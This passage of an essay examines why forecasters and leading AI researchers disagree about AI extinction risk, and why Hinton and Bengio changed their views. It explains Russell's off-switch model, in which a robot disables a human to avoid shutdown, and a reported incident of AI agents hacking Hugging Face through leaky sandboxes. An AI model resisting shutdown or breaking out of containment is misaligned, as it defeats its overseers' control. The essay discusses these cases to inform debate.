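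Someone might put the risk at 25% and give a possible crux a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if the crux happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, or 25%.

Rosenberg and colleagues score a crux by how much of a person's uncertainty it would remove on average. The uncertainty in a probability p is

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

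which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 50%. If c is the chance that the crux happens, and the risk is then p₁ if it does and p₀ if it doesn't, the value of the crux is

$$V = H(p) - \big[c\,H(p_1) + (1-c)\,H(p_0)\big]$$

The highest possible value is H(p), because knowing whether the catastrophe would occur would remove all the uncertainty. The crux in the example scores about 5% of that. At least half of the worried participants had a question in the set that scored at least this high for them, and at least half of the sceptics had one that scored 9.5% or more.

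A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will rise above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be above 0.1%. Even a very good crux will therefore usually barely change a very low estimate.

A good crux for one person also need not reduce the disagreement between two people. The best shared crux was whether the evaluation group METR (then called ARC Evals), or a similar project, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. The pair with a typical result on this question were a sceptic the organisers called Blake and a worried participant they called Yael.

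| | Now | If evaluators find these abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's estimate of the risk | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's estimate of the risk | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the organisers combined into 22%. They calculated that the pair's expected gap would shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 points, or by about 5%. (They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. A plain average of the two possible gaps is about 21.7.)

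If the evaluators find these abilities, Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, so their views will be further apart. The expected convergence comes from the more likely case, in which the evaluators find no such abilities by 2030 and Yael becomes less worried. Blake was harder to move than most sceptics on this question. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance.

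Even some of the worried participants would find such a discovery reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the abilities in time. James, one of the sceptics, pointed out that the abilities might be very weak and that discovering them would lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

### Misunderstanding and short-term expectations

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for why the disagreement lasted. Participants might have failed to understand each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or had world views that differed on much more than AI.

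Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main reason the two groups still disagreed. In a survey at the end, they gave very similar lists of the best arguments for each side. Worried participants knew that the sceptics thought it hard to kill everyone and distrusted theories without real examples. The sceptics could describe instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment, and the commercial pressure on laboratories to be careless. People can list an argument without understanding it well, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. But if ignorance of the arguments had been the main obstacle, 80 hours should have produced a bigger change than 0.02 percentage points.

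Different expectations for 2030 also explained little of the disagreement. By the organisers' measures, any one short-term crux could account for only about 5% to 10% of it. The organisers did not ask how people would react to several surprising events at once, which could matter more than any single event.

Some popular debate topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not have changed their estimate if the American economy grew by an average of 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required testing of AI systems before deployment.

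The sceptics generally said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theoretical arguments, but their standard for a demonstration was fairly demanding. One question was whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples, in different domains, of AI models pursuing the subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts. Neither the median sceptic nor the median worried participant would have updated on such examples. One worried participant thought they were easy to produce. A sceptic expected more such papers and thought they would only mean that people would not trust AI to act on its own.

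The sceptics cared more about events outside the laboratory. Their estimates would have risen to about 1% or more if an AI system autonomously influenced the result of an election, or if AI caused two disasters with a growing number of deaths. They thought both were very unlikely. Someone who wants to persuade a similar sceptic with an experiment should therefore ask beforehand what result would change the sceptic's mind, because a paper that alarms its author may not be enough.

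The worried group had different cruxes. If a panel of experts they trusted agreed that someone had found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, their median estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. Settling the question that matters most to one side may therefore not change the other side's estimate.

### Different centuries and different starting points

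The groups were much closer on whether AI would become powerful than on when it would become dangerous. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. But asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

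The sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. A few important tasks might still need people for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag behind software, and AI would need physical abilities to gain control of resources. Societies might also develop powerful AI without deploying it widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 4%.

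The organisers also asked about a broad group of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a collapse in human well-being, whether through misaligned systems or misuse.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Sceptics' median | Worried participants' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
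| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(Medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole.)

The dispute is partly about timing, as the similar totals suggest, but the list was broad enough for people to agree on the total while expecting quite different disasters. On whether an AI system would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, the medians were 12% and 0.02%. Several participants also acknowledged that nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over centuries. Still, a discussion with a sceptic like James, who said that his or her view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd to 24th centuries, would have to address how fast AI could gain power rather than whether misaligned AI is possible.

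Some of the disagreement was about more than AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes human extinction within decades look very unlikely. The worried participants started from an earlier case of a more intelligent species arriving, in which humans drove large mammals to extinction on most continents. Both are facts about the past, but they don't establish which is the better comparison for AI.

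The choice of starting point also affects how people use arguments with many steps. In the final survey, Yael summed up the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and the worried case as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". An outcome is conjunctive if it requires several things to happen. Giving each of Carlsmith's six steps a probability of 80% puts catastrophe at 26%. But if survival requires six things to go right, each with a probability of 80%, survival is at 26% and catastrophe at 74%. Two people could agree on every number in one of these lists and still disagree about whether to use that list.

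The same event could also lead people to opposite conclusions, as in the chess game that Jern and colleagues describe. Ten participants said a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four saw no net effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people had powerful AI under control, others as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way. Both groups were split, so the disagreement was not simply due to each side interpreting everything in its own favour.

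The world view explanation has been tested less well than the other three, partly because it is inferred from their failure. The Forecasting Research Institute also raises personality as a possible explanation, since the sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question. With 11 people on each side, these are only suggestions for further research.

### Other people's opinions as evidence

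For both groups, the short-term crux with the highest score was whether people they respected would change their minds. The sceptics' median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The worried group's median would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) said their estimates had halved.

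This could be conformity, but the organisers think people would more likely treat the change as information. Careful forecasters who accept an argument after resisting it for years have probably learned something important. That inference is sensible as long as the forecasters reached their conclusions at least partly on their own. If ten people change their minds only because an eleventh did, their agreement adds very little evidence.

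Each side trusted its own authorities much more than the other's. Nine sceptics answered the question about whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates, and seven of them would not have changed their own estimates at all. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if their arguments were unconvincing now, a later change in their opinions shouldn't matter much. Learning the answer would be expected to widen the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by about 10%, because the researchers most likely won't halve their estimates, which would leave the worried participants somewhat more worried and most sceptics unmoved.

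This is a reason to start with the people whose judgement established researchers already rely on when trying to persuade those researchers. Outsiders may find it hard to tell who those people are. A superforecaster's change of mind might impress another superforecaster but mean little to a professor of robotics.

### Forecasts and events since 2023

Most of the questions from 2023 resolve in 2030, and nobody seems to have published new forecasts from the same 22 people. As of December 2026, METR does not appear to have announced the conclusion about self-copying models that would settle the best shared crux. The crux about the alignment researchers doesn't look close to a positive answer either, at least for Christiano. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that he had told a Toronto audience there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

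Some of the tournament's earlier forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
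| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results favour the experts' view of how fast AI would advance. If the results were independent, they would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But they were far from independent, because better language models improved all of them at once.

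Overall, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts in climate technology expected too much progress in their own field, and more than the superforecasters did. For example, their median forecast for capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. A simple rule that nothing would change was also more accurate than the individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur. The sceptics' starting assumption of slow change therefore worked well on most subjects but badly on AI.

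Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk, so the forecasting records so far would not help a professor decide whose risk estimate to adopt.

Superforecasters have since become less conservative about AI's abilities. In a small pilot survey by METR (2025), experts gave a 20% chance that AI research would speed up threefold by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. By the spring of 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected some milestones sooner than the experts did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would manage 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours, while the median expert said 2030. In the next survey, superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and experts 62%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

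These are different groups from those of 2023, and LEAP's experts were not chosen for being worried. The results show that people who favour slow change can revise their expectations of AI considerably when the evidence changes. They don't show whether such people now think extinction more likely, which is a separate question, since the sceptics of 2023 already expected very capable AI this century and still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

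An astonishing result in mathematics can come years early without bringing the two sides any closer on the danger of AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions. Understanding AI reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. In the 2023 project, the sceptics had given a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the worried participants had given 10%. A positive answer to that question would have left the sceptics' median risk estimate at 0.12% and the worried group's at 20%.

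Exact wording can also stop an important event from settling a question. LEAP asked when a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. In June 2026 the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but the Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count, because the models had already been released.

### Scientists who worked with their opponents

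Scientists in other fields have also tried adversarial collaboration, usually by designing an experiment together and publishing the result. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 such projects. Tetlock also worked on the AI project. About 34% said that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that each theory held under different conditions.

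Nobody said the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough. The results can't usually have favoured each side over the other, so this looks like motivated reasoning. Alternatively, scientists whose theories did badly may have been less willing to answer the survey. Isch and colleagues also heard from no one who had started a collaboration and abandoned it, so the true share who updated could well be lower than a third.

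A third is not a discouraging figure for established scientists who had publicly committed to a theory. But it is hard to compare with the AI project, where 15 of 22 people changed a numerical estimate but the typical estimate hardly moved. A scientist who reported updating could have shifted as little as the sceptics did, or enough to abandon a theory. However, one of the arbiters, who had overseen several projects, had never seen anyone change their mind entirely.

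Participants advised including both senior scientists, to make sure that each theory got a fair hearing, and junior ones, who are often less committed to either theory and could help to resolve conflicts and analyse the data. This agrees with the common view of professors, but it is advice from experience, and the survey did not measure whether junior scientists changed their minds more. Differences in rank also caused difficulties. One participant found the start of a project nerve-racking because the colleague who proposed it was "roughly 10 times more accomplished".

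Isch and colleagues recommend that opponents write down before an experiment what they believe and what each result would imply, so that they can't easily reinterpret a defeat. The participants in the AI project did this for dozens of events. When the questions resolve in 2030, the organisers could ask the same 22 people for their estimates again and see whether the estimates had changed as much as the participants predicted.

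## Prominent researchers who changed their position, and some who did not

Most of the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project were anonymous and had no career in AI to protect. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have explained their views publicly, so we can compare some of what they said before and after AI systems improved. One of the best early records is a 2019 argument on Facebook, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, had posted an article in which he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell disagreed, and Bengio tried to keep the discussion constructive.

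### The 2019 exchange

Russell turned his example of the coffee-fetching robot into a simple mathematical model, in which a human might switch the robot off and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is q, the robot's expected reward is 1 − q if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. It therefore presses the button whenever q is above zero, even though it has no hatred or survival instinct.

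LeCun replied that he understood this, but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine were foolish enough to give it an objective without safeguards. In Russell's model, the designers could subtract a penalty c for harming a human. Pressing the button would then be worth 1 − c, and the robot would leave the human alone as long as c was larger than q. Zador pointed out that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that he wanted to prevent that too. The forcefield would bring the robot's expected reward back to 1, because the penalty applies only to harming people. The designers would need another penalty for the forcefield, and Russell saw no hope that they could work out the right objective in advance.

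LeCun thought people could correct an objective when it caused trouble. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this example supported his own position, since Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun later listed some points on which he thought they agreed, including that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives. He suggested that they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective that nobody could modify and enough power to threaten humanity's existence.

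LeCun also thought the debate was premature, writing that they would be "arguing about the sex of angels" until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for autonomous machines with non-trivial intelligence.

Bengio's position was between the two. He wasn't sure that people could solve the alignment problem, but he thought it reasonable to expect that they would, and he did not expect such machines soon. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving it, while Russell was not. Researchers could therefore agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to worry. If failure meant extinction, a 0.1% chance of it would amount to about eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

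### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio had also read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 essay, that he understood the arguments intellectually but had not taken in what they meant for his own career. He believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, that it would probably look quite different from existing systems, and that society would benefit greatly long before then. It seemed too early to design safety methods for systems whose design was still unknown.

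When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which his own research had aimed to add to neural networks for almost a decade. As far as he could tell, its designers had achieved this mainly with more computing power and more or better training, not with any new principle. He had also spent over two years on a method that might supply what was still missing. He changed his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

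A change in when someone expects human-level AI can by itself greatly change their estimate of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bengio had thought human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe if it did. He should then have put the risk over those 20 years at 1%. Raising only the chance of arrival, to 90%, would raise his estimate to 9%.

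Bengio also describes changes in the second number. He writes that he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. The experimental program AutoGPT had shown how easily someone could turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet. And in May 2023 Hinton argued in a Cambridge talk that digital systems have a built-in advantage over brains. Human speech carries about 39 bits a second, whereas copies of a neural network can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster. If that is right, a machine that used only the principles of human intelligence would still end up more intelligent than people.

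Much of the essay is about how hard it was for Bengio to accept this conclusion. He told TIME that it was like learning you had been building a bomb. In the essay, he writes that researchers want to think their work is good for the world, which tempts them to brush the danger aside or look for comforting arguments. He also mentions his 20-month-old grandchild, who is a reason to care about the outcome but not evidence of how likely it is. Bengio acknowledges that biases probably still affect his thinking, and asks people on both sides to avoid overconfidence. He says that claiming to be certain of doom is as closed-minded as ridiculing other people's fears as science fiction.

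He compares the disagreement between researchers to a familiar problem in machine learning, in which several models fit the same data equally well but make very different predictions where there is little data. Nobody has experience with machines more intelligent than people, so researchers who agree about everything they have observed can still expect different futures.

Bengio signed an open letter in 2023 that asked for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He testified before the US Senate and went on to chair the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, according to *The Montreal Pivot* (2025). In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he would really like to be convinced that there was no need to worry. Bengio changed his mind in all four senses, whereas Anna Weber only understood and believed the argument. He understood it by 2019, thought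 its conclusion much more likely in 2023, said so publicly, and changed his work.

Bengio's description of his earlier self seems slightly unfair. In the essay he says that before 2023 he was "somehow looking the other way" on misuse and catastrophe. But he was the one who brought up misuse in the 2019 thread. He asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would unleash dangerous AI out of greed for power, and warned that more powerful systems would leave society less time to react to mistakes. His account makes the change look more sudden than it was. Other researchers' accounts of changing their minds may do the same, and this would be harder to check because few of them left such a detailed record of their earlier views.

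### Hinton's change of mind

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he had thought machines more intelligent than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and that he obviously no longer thought so, WHDH reported. Until the year before, he had considered language systems powerful but inferior to people, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He then began to suspect that what goes on inside these systems may be better than what goes on in the brain, as DW reported in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*.

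These reasons are all about what the systems can do and how they work. None is a response to Russell, or to anyone else who had long argued that AI could be dangerous. Hinton seems to have been persuaded mainly by watching the technology he had helped to invent, and his argument about digital copies then helped persuade Bengio.

Leaving Google made it easier for Hinton to speak. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google" (reprinted in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*). He was 75 and said it was time to retire anyway, according to TechPowerUp (2023). If only concern for his position had kept him quiet, we would expect him to have said on leaving that he had been worried for years. Instead he described a recent change, and WHDH notes that he had spoken publicly about AI's potential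 for harm while still at Google. His account fits a change of mind prompted by new evidence better than a fear he had long hidden. Motivated reasoning is still possible, because a person near retirement may find it easier to see a danger in their life's work, perhaps without realizing it.

Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 and is still warning about existential risk in 2026.

### Why 2023 and not 2019

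Russell, a respected colleague, had explained the central argument to Bengio four years before it alarmed him. By 2023, Hinton's point about digital copies and the ease of making agents had added something to that argument, but the alignment problem and instrumental convergence were the same as before. The systems had changed much more than the argument. Millions of people had also tried ChatGPT, companies were competing to release rivals, and eminent scientists were signing letters. In Bengio's account, the systems affected him first. ChatGPT impressed him within a month or two, but his concern grew gradually over the winter and spring, and he describes reading more about AI safety only after that.

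LeCun knew the same arguments, saw the same systems, and had shared the Turing Award with both of the colleagues who changed their minds, but he did not become worried. The difference seems to be in how each man interpreted the systems. GPT-4 was getting better at the ability Bengio had thought was missing. LeCun regards large language models as more or less a dead end, so he sees improvements in them as weak evidence about when machines will match people.

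### LeCun since 2019

LeCun has nevertheless changed his mind about timing. In 2019 he saw no good design for an autonomous machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. By 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he thought human-level AI was possible within 5 to 10 years, probably with designs that go beyond language models. That is close to the early part of Bengio's range. But LeCun expects future systems to pursue objectives with built-in guardrails that make them safe, as careful engineering makes aeroplanes safe. Bengio, by contrast, argues that advanced AI should be more like a predictive model of the world than an agent with goals, according to *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a personal blog post.

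Convincing LeCun that powerful AI is coming soon would achieve little, because he already thinks it may be. His disagreement is about whether the guardrails will hold.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun was unconcerned about this and other recent incidents. He said the agents had done what people asked them to do, but their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

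This explanation may well be correct, but it fits awkwardly with his 2019 argument. He said then that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine without safeguards, and he now says that a leading laboratory built its safeguards very badly. If AI safety depends on competent engineering, incompetent engineering at the companies with the most advanced systems is a reason to worry. LeCun could reply that all technologies improve this way, since early jetliners lost their wings and engineers learned from it. That reply works as long as the failures are small enough to learn from, and Bengio's last point in the 2019 thread was that with more powerful systems they might not be.

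LeCun has been blunter about other people's fears in 2026. In May he called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and wrong, and said they were harming teenagers' mental health, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction. According to 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026), he argued that AI advances gradually in many separate areas, so a system with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule over people. He also said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Those are large exceptions because AI companies use software to build their next systems, and a worried researcher would say that gradual progress elsewhere is little comfort if progress in software is fast.

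He also distrusts many of the people who warn about AI. He told Forlini that those working in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement long concerned with risks from AI. He called the movement "super toxic" and described Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as "deluded". More warnings from Anthropic are therefore unlikely to persuade him. But distrust can't be the whole explanation, because he also disagrees with Hinton and Bengio, whom he has known for decades and whose concern came from their own field.

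LeCun has a financial interest in the answer as well. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models and has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026). If language models turned out to be enough, his company would lose much of its purpose. But he was already dismissing the danger in 2019, long before raising that money, so AMI Labs can't be where his view came from. (He worked for Facebook at the time, which had its own interest in AI.)

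LeCun used to want someone to have the beginnings of a design before having the debate, but that condition no longer separates him from Bengio. A better test of his present position would be a system of the kind he favours finding a way around guardrails that its designers considered sound. He hasn't said that this would change his mind, but it would contradict what he expects, unlike another escape from a leaky sandbox.

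### Melanie Mitchell and Michael Jordan

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has studied AI and human thought for about four decades, doubts the usual picture of advanced AI for different reasons. In June 2023 she and LeCun debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on whether AI research poses an existential threat. In her 2026 Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, she argues that AI systems are brilliant at some tasks but fail unexpectedly at very similar ones, and that the usual tests don't reveal this. Researchers at Apple, for instance, added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. The models they tested then did substantially worse.

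Those models are now out of date, and Mitchell herself notes that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so examples from school arithmetic are weak evidence of what the best systems can do. Her broader claim that their abilities are uneven could still be right. But unevenness doesn't obviously make AI safer, since an uneven agent could be excellent at breaking into networks and poor at judging when to stop.

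Mitchell also objects to thinking of AI as a single mind. She discusses an alternative view in which language models are cultural technologies that transform society gradually, like the printing press or the library. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a related position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, comparing AI to electricity and the internet. Mitchell warns that people who imagine an agent with a humanlike urge for power will favour more aggressive regulation, such as limits on computing power. This is a good criticism of some public discussion, but it doesn't apply to Russell's robot, which disables the human without having any humanlike urges.

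Mitchell does worry about AI. In an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she said that people trust these systems too much and hand over control to them in harmful ways, as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum feared in the 1960s and 70s. She thinks some of the field's most famous figures are wrong to describe AI as sentient or scheming. She doesn't name an event that would change her mind, though her essay describes the sort of evidence she finds lacking. She wants AI researchers to use careful control experiments, like those psychologists use with babies and animals, to check whether a system succeeds for the right reasons. A persuader would presumably have to rule out simpler explanations for an example of "scheming" before it would interest her.

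Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer at Berkeley and at the French institute Inria, is more dismissive. In October 2026 he told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term. He describes Hinton as arguing that people have worked out how the brain functions, can reproduce it in silicon, and can combine what many copies learn until the result is superintelligent. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. But Hinton's argument doesn't need the first step, because he suspects that neural networks may work better than brains, in which case it hardly matters whether they work like brains. Companies already copy trained networks exactly, so the doubtful part is whether pooling what the copies learn would take them far beyond people. There is a reasonable case for doubting this, but Jordan doesn't make it in the interview.

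Jordan also criticizes the people making the argument, saying that many of the young staff at AI companies are naive and have never done real engineering, and that Hinton has never created a company that offers real services to real people. Experience with real products is relevant to whether safeguards will work in practice, but it has little to do with whether digital minds can share knowledge quickly. Jordan speaks more kindly of Bengio, because Bengio works directly on safety. People like Jordan may therefore listen to researchers who do practical work, even when they dismiss warnings.

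Like LeCun, Jordan blames the Hugging Face incident on bad engineering, and he expects more such incidents. It is reasonable for him not to change his mind because of events he predicted. But if he would explain every incident this way, no incident could show that he is wrong, and a persuader would do better to ask him which failures good engineering should make impossible.

### Changes of position in 2025 and 2026

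The debate became much louder in September 2026, when the young researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people at the leading companies believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes growing alarm inside the industry. Among established researchers, Paul Christiano stated a change of view most clearly. He said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

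Christiano seems to have changed his mind about how soon to expect the danger. He was not a sceptic before, as he had worked on alignment for years.

Others heard the same warnings and did not change their minds. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the idea that humanity could be gone within five years and thinks that dwelling on it distracts from harms AI is already causing. But he also defends Coxon against personal attacks. He accepts that Coxon, who spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, can report what employees there think, and he separates this from what Coxon could only guess. Jordan and LeCun, by contrast, mostly explain such warnings by the character and motives of the people giving them.

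Established researchers who publicly became less worried are much harder to find. There may be few of them, but they would be hard to find even if there were many, because someone who decides that their job is endangering humanity may resign and give interviews, while someone whose estimate of the risk falls from 20% to 5% has no particular reason to announce it. The 2023 forecasting project recorded everyone's estimates, and several worried participants lowered theirs, some because officials and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. Public warnings may therefore make some researchers less worried by drawing that attention.

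### Age, friends and freedom to speak

The table separates four influences that people often run together when they explain why an eminent researcher did or did not change their mind.

| Researcher | Evidence from AI systems | Arguments | Personal ties | Freedom from career costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Language systems improved much faster than he expected | Digital copies can share what they learn | None among his stated reasons | Retired from Google at 75 |
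| Bengio | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Knew Russell's in 2019, read more in 2023 | Cites Hinton, thanks colleagues | University professor, but his self-image was at stake |
| LeCun | Considers language models a dead end | Knows instrumental convergence and rejects it | Shared the Turing Award with both, distrusts effective altruists | Runs a company built on a rival approach |
| Mitchell | Stresses uneven abilities and flawed tests | Rejects the picture of AI as a single mind | Not a stated reason | Works at an independent research institute |
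| Jordan | Blames incidents on bad engineering | Finds Hinton's argument not credible | Respects Bengio's practical work, distrusts company staff | Emeritus professor aged 70 |

Both researchers who changed their minds say that new systems surprised them, which fits the preference for demonstrations among the sceptical forecasters of 2023. Freedom from career risk seems less important, since Jordan has about as much of it as Hinton and still says that superintelligence is science fiction.

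Personal ties are the hardest influence to judge. Bengio thanks 15 people at the end of his essay, including David Krueger, who had spent hundreds of hours discussing AI risk with machine learning researchers. That shows they were in contact by 2023, but not that Krueger changed Bengio's mind, since the 15 may only have commented on a draft.

Hinton was 75 and Bengio was 59 when they announced that they had changed their minds, and few scientists have had comparable careers. They are counterexamples to any strict version of Planck's principle. But their cases don't show how often senior researchers change their minds, since changing their minds is part of the reason we hear about them. Suppose that 10 out of 200 equally eminent researchers had changed their minds, and that journalists wrote ten times as much about each of them as about each of the others. About a third of the coverage would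 then be about the 5% who changed their minds.

No one can know what Bengio would have thought of ChatGPT if he had never read Russell's book or moderated the argument with LeCun. He might have seen it only as a remarkable product. If the earlier discussions did prepare him, they took about four years to have their main effect, and a follow-up like Gates's, five or six months after he read the book, would have found him more aware of the risk but still feeling good about his research and not planning to change it.
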